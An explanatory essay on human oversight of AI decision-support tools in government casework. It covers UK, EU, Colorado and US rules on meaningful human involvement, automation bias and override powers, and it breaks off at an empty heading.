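# Human Oversight of AI Recommendations in Government Casework

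## How AI recommendations enter government casework

Human oversight of AI recommendations in government casework means that a public employee checks what software has produced about a person's case, and has the power to depart from it, before the agency acts. The cases are routine government decisions, such as whether a family gets food assistance, whether a refugee may stay in the country, or whether a care assistant may go on working with children. A growing number of agencies use decision support, meaning software that supplies a score, a warning, a proposed answer or a written summary for such a case before an officer decides it. An officer here is any public employee who decides or signs the individual case.

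As Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), UK data protection law gives people specific safeguards when a significant decision relies on automated processing alone, and those safeguards no longer apply once a human has been meaningfully involved. What counts as meaningful involvement is much less clear for an officer who handles dozens of files a day, as many do, than for one who has ample time for a single file.

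### General rules and too many cases

In mass adjudication, an agency applies one set of rules to a very large number of people, one case at a time. For example, the federal government pays for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, but state officials register applicants, assess whether they qualify and make sure they receive their benefit. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) puts the average benefit at $187 a month.

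In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with the public and have real discretion over what people get. Some discretion is unavoidable because general rules cannot settle every case. Los Angeles County's handbook for its general relief programme runs to 417 pages, yet a caseworker must still judge whether an applicant's muddled pay records fit its definitions. Street-level bureaucrats also nearly always have more clients than they can attend to properly. They cope by building routines, sorting people into familiar types and saving their effort for the cases that seem to need it. Lipsky argued that these habits, added together, are the policy the public actually receives. Officials were therefore signing off hurried decisions long before AI, and a fair test of decision support compares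 it with the overstretched office that existed before.

Short staffing is also a major reason agencies want the software. In Hawaii, Shorey reports, one in four public-sector jobs stood empty, and Idaho's head of human resources was looking for ways to enrol people in state benefits with fewer staff. In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how software changes casework in two stages. First, the street-level bureaucrat becomes a "screen-level" one, who decides cases through a program's forms and prompts. Later, in a "system-level" bureaucracy, the program decides the case and the staff only build and maintain it. Decision support belongs to the screen-level stage. The officer still decides, but the software increasingly influences the officer's starting point.

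AI recommendations are now common in government casework. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin et al., 2026), a study for the French government that also covered thirteen other countries, found that the most frequent uses were help with writing, searching large bodies of regulation, summarising documents, prioritisation, case handling and detecting anomalies. It is harder to find out how many individual decisions involve these tools. When a member of the British parliament asked what percentage of child maintenance cases staff handled with help from AI, the responsible department replied that it did not hold that data and that trained caseworkers remained accountable for the decisions (UK Parliament, *Children*, 2026).

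### Scores, flags, recommendations and summaries

A risk score is a number or grade that a statistical model derives from past cases to estimate how likely an event is, such as a child coming to harm at home. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that most predictive tools in public services classify people by risk or some other value so that the agency can prioritize some of them. The score comes with no instruction, so the officer has to work out what a 14 out of 20 means for the family in the file. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of child welfare caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they attributed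 the difference to the algorithm, which they thought relied too heavily on historical data and particular risk factors and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, though Wildeman found no principled resistance to such tools.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the main state benefits, receives a lot of post that is not on its own forms. It passes about 25,000 scanned documents a day through two models. The first flags letters for attention if they contain signs that the writer is vulnerable, such as mentions of suicide, domestic abuse or financial hardship. According to *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, DWP's public record of the tool, this model produces a daily list of document numbers, each with a theme. An analytics team assesses the list, and staff can call up the original letter and decide whether to step in. The second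 model labels the unflagged letters by topic, for example as a change of address.

A flag mostly determines which cases officers look at and how soon. When DWP's model flags a letter, a member of staff reads it quickly. A desperate letter that the model misses goes through the ordinary channel with a label about, say, an address. A caseworker may still notice it, because the older procedures remain in place, but nothing on the screen shows that the model missed it. Before launch, DWP tested the models on at least fifteen synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and reports no failures. Staff then reviewed the live outputs daily and adjusted the thresholds. This is sensible practice, but the initial test was far too small to measure rare errors. At 25,000 documents a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 25 errors a day.

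Some tools go further and recommend an outcome. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which it described to the ICO, the UK's information regulator, during an investigation. Each of the tool's "business rules" includes or excludes records according to set conditions and recommends the next immigration action to consider. The ministry says the tool is meant to let staff spend their time on casework instead of searching for the next suitable record. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which drew on a year of freedom of information requests, describes it as an algorithm that picks out migrants for particular decisions or for enforcement. The campaign group complained to the ICO about the tool in August 2025, and *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed it among the Home Office's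 AI deployments in October 2026.

Some decision support involves no machine learning. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined Avola, a rule engine that encodes the Dutch law on welfare eligibility. Legal experts validate the encoding, and municipal caseworkers use the tool when making their own determinations, over which they keep final discretion. At the other end of the range, Shorey describes a generative AI tool that Nevada was developing for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. It was designed to transcribe the hearing, summarise the evidence and write an analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human reviewer would then approve or override the analysis.

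In all these systems the officer starts from an existing answer, so the task shifts from working out a result to looking for a reason to reject one. One difficulty is the tendency to accept that answer, which psychologists study as automation bias. Nevada's plan raised another, because the tool would retrieve laws that a reviewer might not have known about. A state official called it "somewhat of a training tool as well", but a reviewer who learns the law from the tool has little basis for noticing when the tool gets it wrong.

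A summary condenses the file, and a draft gives the officer text to edit and sign. Moon and colleagues say summaries appeal because caseworkers struggle to find what matters in dense case notes. But a summary also comes between the officer and the evidence. Since April 2026 the Home Office has used a language model to turn the transcript of an asylum interview into the summary that the decision maker reads, as Illingworth reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). Applicants can correct the interview record but never see the summary. The ministry checked 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights group, adds that the ministry's subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The 22% holds for the unchecked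 summaries only if the checked ones were typical, but with so few checks, nobody can say with confidence that the others are better.

### Summaries at the Disclosure and Barring Service

There is a fuller public account of a tool at the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), the UK body that keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. DBS caseworkers decide who goes on the lists. It is an offence for a barred person to seek such work or for an employer to knowingly give it to them. Most of the information caseworkers use comes in referrals, which are files of evidence that employers and other organisations send when they believe someone has caused harm or may do so. At the first stage of a discretionary case, the caseworker follows DBS guidance to establish whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and whether the person has worked,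 works or might in future work in a regulated role.

The UK government asks public bodies to publish a standard description of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences their decisions, and gives guidance in *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. In October 2026 the DBS published such a record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The tool uses three models. One searches the documents for relevant passages, one writes captions for the images, and GPT OSS 120B, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, writes the text. The tool produces a PDF of key points, each with a citation to its source document, and adds it to the case automatically when a caseworker first opens the file. A triage team of about sixteen people, who review each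 referral first, use the tool for all of their roughly 1,200 cases a month, which Illingworth calculates is three or four cases per person per day.

The DBS says in the record that the tool makes no automated decisions and that the triage caseworkers review the evidence and decide "as before". It also warns that caseworkers may rely too much on the summaries, and lists training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance as remedies. To catch inaccuracies, it adds automated checks that test whether each statement in the summary follows from the passages that the search step retrieved.

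Illingworth objects that a summary can omit something important. If the search step misses a page, the summary can be faithful to every passage it was built from, pass the automated checks and have working citations, yet leave out the one allegation that mattered. The caseworker then sees no problem in the summary and closes the case. The objection seems right about the automated checks, but it has less force against the mandatory review, because a caseworker who reads the source documents will find the missing page. Protection against omissions therefore depends mainly on whether sixteen people keep reading whole files after reading a good summary. The DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, fifteen redacted training cases of at most 60 pages each, and about 140 real cases, but has not published how often the summaries are accurate.

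### Overrides and errors

An override is an officer's decision that departs from the AI recommendation. It is easy to recognise when the software recommends an outcome, such as refusing a claim that the officer then pays. It is harder to identify with a risk score, which doesn't specify a decision. With a summary, there may be nothing to record, because the officer may simply read the file and disagree with the summary. Officers can also depart from a tool without visibly overriding it. Moon and colleagues cite field studies in which child welfare workers spotted faulty outputs and overrode them, and others in which workers altered what they entered until the tool gave a result they could accept. In the second situation, the agency's data would show agreement. An override can also be a mistake, if the software was right.

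The software itself makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, as when DWP's scanner lists a letter from a person in no difficulty. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there, such as the desperate letter filed under change of address. The harm these mistakes do depends on what the output is used for. A false positive from the scanner wastes a few minutes of staff time. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is also testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and that staff make all the decisions. A false positive from that model puts a claimant who has done nothing wrong through an investigation.

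The two errors also differ in whether an officer gets the chance to correct them. When a system flags cases for review, an officer sees the false positives and can dismiss them, but usually never sees the false negatives, however carefully they review the flagged cases. An omission from a summary is similar to a false negative, except that an officer can still find the missing evidence by opening the file. When a system recommends outcomes, officers see both kinds of error, provided that every case comes with a recommendation and every recommendation goes to an officer. If refusal counts as the positive result, a false positive is advice to refuse someone who is entitled to the money, and a false negative is advice to pay someone who is not.

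### An invented benefits office

The DBS has published its caseload but no accuracy figure, and DWP has published its volume of post but no error rate in live use. In a hypothetical office, all of these numbers can be known.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations a day from its decision-support system, each to pay or refuse a claim. The system is wrong in 5% of cases, meaning an officer who worked through the whole file would reach the opposite result. These errors include both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from correct recommendations. The office has 20 officers, who each work 360 minutes a day. A full check, in which an officer reads the evidence, applies the rules and compares the result with the recommendation, takes 20 minutes.

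By the end of the day, each of the 1,000 decisions has an officer's name on it. How many of the wrong recommendations can 20 people find in the time they have? What would have to be true of the remaining cases for an officer's name to mean that a person made the decision?

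## When the law treats a decision as made by a human

The law can treat a decision as automated even if an officer signed it. Data protection law in the European Union and the UK separates assisted decisions from solely automated ones. A decision is assisted if a person makes it with the help of software output, such as a score or a recommendation, and solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved. Claimants have extra rights against solely automated decisions, and in the EU an agency needs specific permission to make them. Agencies therefore have a reason to describe their tools as decision support, and the legal test of meaningful human involvement is the main check on whether that description is accurate.

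### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that rest on the person's explicit consent, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need such a law. Since refusing a benefit plainly has a legal effect, most arguments about welfare cases are about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

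In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together Europe's data protection regulators, rejected a literal reading of Article 22, under which one click by an official would be enough to take a decision outside the article. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result.

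In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt and supplies the scores to lenders (C-634/21). An applicant who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score and received only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. That would have left the applicant without a full explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score.

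For a public agency, this means that an officer's later signature may not be enough for the law to treat a decision as made by a human. It is less certain how far the judgment reaches, because it concerned a separate company and a private contract, while a benefits office may well calculate its own scores. The concern about a gap in protection still applies. The court also did not say how to measure "strongly". The word could refer to how often officers follow the score, or to whether the score actually causes their decisions.

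### The UK's five criteria

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The new Article 22A took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making*. Under it, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK statute therefore includes the word "meaningful", which in the EU comes from guidelines.

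The same reform made it easier to take solely automated decisions openly. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the effects of its new guidance, describes a move from prohibiting these decisions to requiring safeguards for them. A British agency may generally automate a significant decision if it tells people about it, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on especially sensitive information such as health data, so they cover much of the work on disability benefits. Outside those cases, an agency that cannot provide real human involvement in making a decision can lawfully automate it with these safeguards instead of claiming that a human made it.

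In March 2026 the regulator published draft guidance on what real involvement consists of. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that the human should do or have:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
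- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

An agency can show that an officer has authority and training once, with a job description and a course record, but the officer must assess the decision and take the data into account for every file. A heavy caseload strains these two steps first. Under the draft, the human should apply the criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because some decisions will then go out unchecked.

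In the hypothetical benefits office, each of the 1,000 daily decisions would have to meet this standard. If officers properly examined 300 files and signed the other 700 unread, the office would have made 300 human decisions and 700 automated ones. The office might learn how many of the 700 were wrong by sampling finished cases, but those decisions would still lack the required human involvement.

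The involvement must also come before the agency applies the decision, while the officer can still change it. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, there is meaningful human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part and to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, since reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

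The ICO says that a system applying a simple rule that a human set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision. A benefits agency whose software refuses everyone above an income limit could therefore argue that people made the decision when they wrote the rule. Yet the ICO also says that design work happens too early to influence any particular outcome. The two statements are compatible if the exception covers only rules that require no evaluation of the person. Comparing a known income with a limit might then qualify, but working out someone's income from irregular payslips would not.

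All of this is still provisional. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and no final version appeared to be out by early December. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), the ICO plans to keep the older guidance available until it finalises the update, which will then inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The loophole objection

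Most governments have asked for less than this. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other official documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their central principle. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions, and most of these also give people a right to human intervention afterwards.

Another 14 stress the official's discretion, and ten of those concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, defended its tool for screening reports of child neglect by arguing that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions".

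Only seven documents call for meaningful human input. They broadly agree that the person must be able to disagree with the tool, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the tool's answer. Green objected that none of them gave a standard for judging whether a particular review was meaningful. The ICO's draft now partly provides one, although it sets no minimum time for a review or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

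Green objects, more basically, that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions do not cover many of the tools that cause public concern, because a human already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public work. The restrictions may also encourage agencies to add a superficial review to escape the rules. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, made the same point in its June comments on the ICO's draft, warning of "the simple loophole of a human pressing a button" while the system makes every decision that matters.

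EPIC's objection misreads the rule. Under the regulator's draft, published two months earlier, human involvement must be active. Someone who merely presses the button is not meaningfully involved, so the decision remains solely automated and the claimant keeps the safeguards. The ICO had taken the same view in 2020, when it wrote that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

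It is much stronger as a prediction about practice. Agencies classify their own decisions, and a claimant cannot see whether an officer spent twenty minutes on the file or ten seconds. The ICO's work on recruitment shows how self-classification can go wrong. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as Chambers reports in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Those employers did not realise this.

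The ICO takes a more relaxed view in its impact assessment. It infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many organisations call their systems "decision support" and those systems "retain a level of human involvement". That does not follow, because the involvement may be far from meaningful. The ICO also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the recruitment findings give reason to doubt such reports.

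### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses a different test. For decisions from 1 January 2027, it covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring the person or recommending a result. The law covers such a tool even when a human makes the final decision.

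California's rules, which start on the same day, keep the older design. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a business uses an output to make a decision without human involvement. A business can avoid them by having a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

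Influence is hard to prove from outside, so Colorado's Attorney General added a presumption in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone, and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

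The organisation can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority, expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. It also helps if the person decided against the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager sees the AI scores but also interviews every candidate and examines their work. The organisation can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of that review, but it cannot if the manager simply hired the top name on the list.

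The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the records, which is an advantage over letting agencies classify themselves. Business groups dislike it. Commenting on the October draft for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the presumption to be narrowed to the statutory standard. However, the statute expressly allows the Attorney General to use presumptions to clarify "materially influence".

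Coverage brings limited protections. The organisation must give notice that it uses the tool, explain an adverse decision within thirty days, and offer "meaningful human review" on request, to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the statute, the reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's uses, limits and main factors. But this review happens only after an adverse decision, and only if the person asks for it. Green had criticised rights of this kind because many of the people harmed lack the means or knowledge to use them.

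It is unclear whether the scheme binds public agencies. The statute lists essential government services and public benefits among the areas it covers, including decisions on eligibility and renewal. But its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and it does not specify whether that includes a state or county benefits office. A private contractor running eligibility checks would fit that description more easily. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included the example of a tool that leads to a cut in someone's energy subsidy, but its definitions did not settle whether public agencies are bound.

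The rules' practical effect is also uncertain. Staney reported that, as of early December, they had been adopted but were not yet final, and a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Three hard cases

An officer who agrees with a tool 99% of the time is not necessarily rubber-stamping its recommendations. Suppose the tool is right 99% of the time, so it makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. An officer who overrides only those 10 recommendations agrees with the tool 990 times. An officer who overrides 10 recommendations at random also agrees with it 990 times, but on average corrects 0.1 mistakes and introduces 9.9 new ones. The officers have the same agreement rate, but their catch rates (the share of wrong recommendations they override) are 100% and, on average, 1%.

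The ICO's criteria work well here because they concern what the officer does with each file and set no limit on agreement. An officer who assesses the evidence every time has made the decision, however often the tool reaches the same answer. The SCHUFA test is harder to apply. If drawing "strongly" on a score just means usually agreeing with it, careful officers' decisions would count as automated whenever the tool was very accurate. It makes more sense to ask whether the officer would have decided the same file differently if the tool had recommended the opposite. Colorado's rules, which count departures from the output as useful evidence, have a milder form of the same problem, because a conscientious officer will have fewer departures to show as the tool improves.

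An officer who decides a case after reading only an AI summary of the file may have full authority and good training, and she forms her own view before anything happens to the claimant. It is unclear, however, whether she has taken the relevant data into account. The stricter reading, that she has not, seems better for casework because she cannot weigh a letter that the summary left out. The argument for the other reading is that senior officials have always decided matters on briefing notes written by someone else.

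Even so, "solely automated" is an odd name for what she does, because she, not the software, reached the conclusion. The ordinary duty of officials to consider relevant evidence may describe her failure more accurately than data protection law does. Colorado's statute excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, unless they also produce something like a score or recommendation that influences the decision. A claimant refused because of a bad summary might therefore have no right to a review under the statute, even though it requires reviewers to look at the primary evidence.

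The last officer reviews every recommended refusal thoroughly and lets every recommended payment go through. This is more systematic than spot-checking, and it protects claimants from the most immediate harm. But the ICO treats approving a benefit as having a legal effect, just like refusing one, so although the refusals are human decisions, the payments are solely automated. A British office could run such a system lawfully if it acknowledged that the payments were automated, put the required safeguards in place, and met the stricter conditions wherever it used health data. An EU office would normally need a law authorising the automated payments. The arrangement would cause little difficulty in Colorado, where the rights to an explanation and a review arise only after an adverse outcome.

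It would still leave some errors uncorrected. In the invented office, officers who open only the refusals cannot catch a wrongful payment, and a claimant who has spent the money may later have to repay it.

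## What the rules say an overseer must be able to do

A British agency can often automate a decision without human involvement if it does so openly. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of certain systems, and the American and Canadian governments have given their own agencies similar instructions. To comply, an agency must put someone in a position to depart from the system's output, with enough competence and information to know when to do so. Some of the rules also require that this person be able to stop the system, or have the employer's support. The rules agree fairly closely on these powers, but none specifies how much time an officer should have for a case.

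### Which systems need an overseer

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and helping to examine asylum applications. The duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. EU legislators postponed the original date of August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

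The provider, usually the company or agency that develops a system, judges whether it is high-risk, and national authorities supervise that judgment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason to call a system low-risk.

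Systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, can be exempt from the high-risk category. Human involvement can help show that a task is minor, but adding a compulsory human review does not make it minor. The Commission says a tool that shows an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits decision may be preparatory. A tool that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" is not, because it plays a decisive role in the assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. If the invented benefits office were in the EU, its system would therefore be high-risk, even though an officer signs each of the 1,000 daily decisions.

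It is harder to tell whether tools that summarise are exempt. In another of the draft's examples, software that files scanned visa documents into fixed folders may be exempt if it does not hide documents, label material as more or less useful, or suggest whether the applicant is credible. Because any summary hides some of the file, a tool like the one the Home Office uses for asylum interviews would be difficult to exempt in the EU, although it recommends no outcome. Colorado's statute, by contrast, generally excludes tools that only summarise.

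The draft is not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation on it closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reported that the Commission would adopt a final version by the end of the year, while the law firm Slaughter and May said there was no formal timeline. No final version appeared to have been published by early December. The Commission is also preparing separate guidance on how to meet the high-risk requirements, which should matter more to officers than the classification rules. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

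### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (paragraph 2). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both (paragraph 3). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the benefits office. The current wording, consolidated to 27 July 2026, is in *Article 14* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

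Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

First, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. This is difficult for an officer who sees only her own cases. In the invented office, each officer receives about 50 of the day's 1,000 recommendations. If the software misread the payslips of people with two jobs, she might see two such claims and take them for oddities. A colleague who looked at all 1,000 results together would be much more likely to see the pattern. An agency would therefore do well to assign this part of the job to someone other than the officers, or at least to pool what the officers notice.

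Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This requirement is aimed particularly at systems that give people information or recommendations to act on. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, too. For a child welfare risk score, that would include knowing how often families with that score come to harm.

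The fourth power, the one most people associate with oversight, is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This wording is broad, so a policy that let officers override a recommendation only with a supervisor's approval would be hard to reconcile with it, unless the supervisor was the designated overseer.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". Stopping the software protects later claimants from its errors, which overriding it on one claim would not do. A factory machine is usually safe once it stops, but claimants still need their money when benefits software stops, so a safe state would have to include some other way of deciding claims. The Act leaves open whether every officer should have this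 power. It would be odd if any one of 20 officers could switch off the whole office's system alone, but each should at least be able to reach someone who can.

All five clauses concern what people are able to do, and none requires an officer to do it. A provider could put an override button on every screen and supply a good manual, and the office could still approve recommendations without reading them. Under the Act, the deployer is mostly responsible for preventing this.

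### What the agency must add

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The first three overlap with the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful human involvement. Support does not appear in those criteria, and the clause does not define it. It could cover technical help, access to a lawyer, or a manager who backs officers when they disagree with the software. It could also cover time, since a trained officer with full authority does not have the support she needs if she gets two minutes for a file that needs twenty. That reading seems natural, but an agency could object that the clause never mentions time or workload.

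The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The separation matters because a second person who simply countersigns the first one's conclusion adds little protection.

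However, EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person check on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Public bodies in these areas are among the most likely to use the technology, and a false match there could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The Act never requires a two-person check for an ordinary benefits decision, however much depends on it.

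### Why awareness is hard to enforce

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a psychological bias. They find two problems with the provision, one about who bears the duty and one about proof.

The Act places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But psychologists have also linked automation bias to many other factors, including workload, task complexity, training, tiredness and accountability for the result. The deployer, such as a benefits office, controls most of these. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because the "competence, training" and "support" in Article 26(2) make most sense when read together with Article 14. They call this reading plausible but concede that the text does not state it.

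They also expect some providers to treat the clause as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not make oversight effective.

If effectiveness is the standard, a regulator needs evidence that officers were over-relying on the system. Awareness is a state of mind, so the obvious evidence would be automation bias itself, which is hard to prove after the event. If an officer in the invented office signs a wrongful refusal, she may have deferred to the software, or she may have read the file and made the same mistake herself. That decision alone can't show which happened. Researchers usually establish the bias with experiments and many observations, and re-running an office's work as an experiment for a court case would be slow and expensive.

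It may also be unclear which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring. A provider states that its system treats groups fairly if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. But if there were ten candidates of each sex, the system selected four men and three women, and an overseer could reasonably conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The provider's measure may not be valid under EU discrimination law either. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can tell whether the overseer was biased towards the machine.

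They conclude that expert testimony is the practical route for now. A psychologist could examine the conditions in which officers worked, the warnings they received and the time stamps on their decisions.

The problem of proof seems less severe for benefits than for hiring. Entitlement rules usually give a right answer, or at least one that most careful officers would reach from the full file. A benefits office also makes enough decisions to provide the many observations that a single lawsuit lacks. It could measure its officers' catch rate, and a regulator could demand the result. Laux and Ruschemeier have shown that a duty phrased as awareness is hard to enforce one case at a time. A duty to measure and reduce over-reliance across the whole office would be easier to check, but the Act does not clearly impose one. Laux and Ruschemeier make the more modest suggestion that the technical standards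 on oversight should refer to current research on the bias, so that providers have to keep up with it.

They also warn that a provider worried about automation bias might design a system that encourages people to reject its advice too often. The Act does not name this opposite bias, and they think the omission could reflect a choice to tolerate human error more readily than deference to machines. Claimants may not share that preference. In the invented office, 95% of recommendations are right, and an officer who overrides a correct recommendation to pay denies a claimant money they are owed.

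### The American memorandum

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept much of its structure, although the think tank Brookings notes that it merged the earlier categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact". The memorandum is addressed to federal departments and agencies, so it would not normally cover the state caseworkers who decide SNAP claims.

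AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency using such a system must periodically train its operators to interpret and act on that particular system's output. It must also ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use. Where practicable, the system needs a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI function.

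The memorandum's oversight requirements cover roughly the same ground as Article 14 in less detail. The memorandum does not mention automation bias, and it does not say that an officer must be free to depart from an individual output, though "intervention" presumably includes this. It is stronger on testing, requiring an agency to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, have someone outside the development team review that assessment, and keep monitoring performance afterwards.

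It also lets each agency's chief AI officer waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Short staffing could push agencies to use the second ground. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

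### The dispute over Homeland Security

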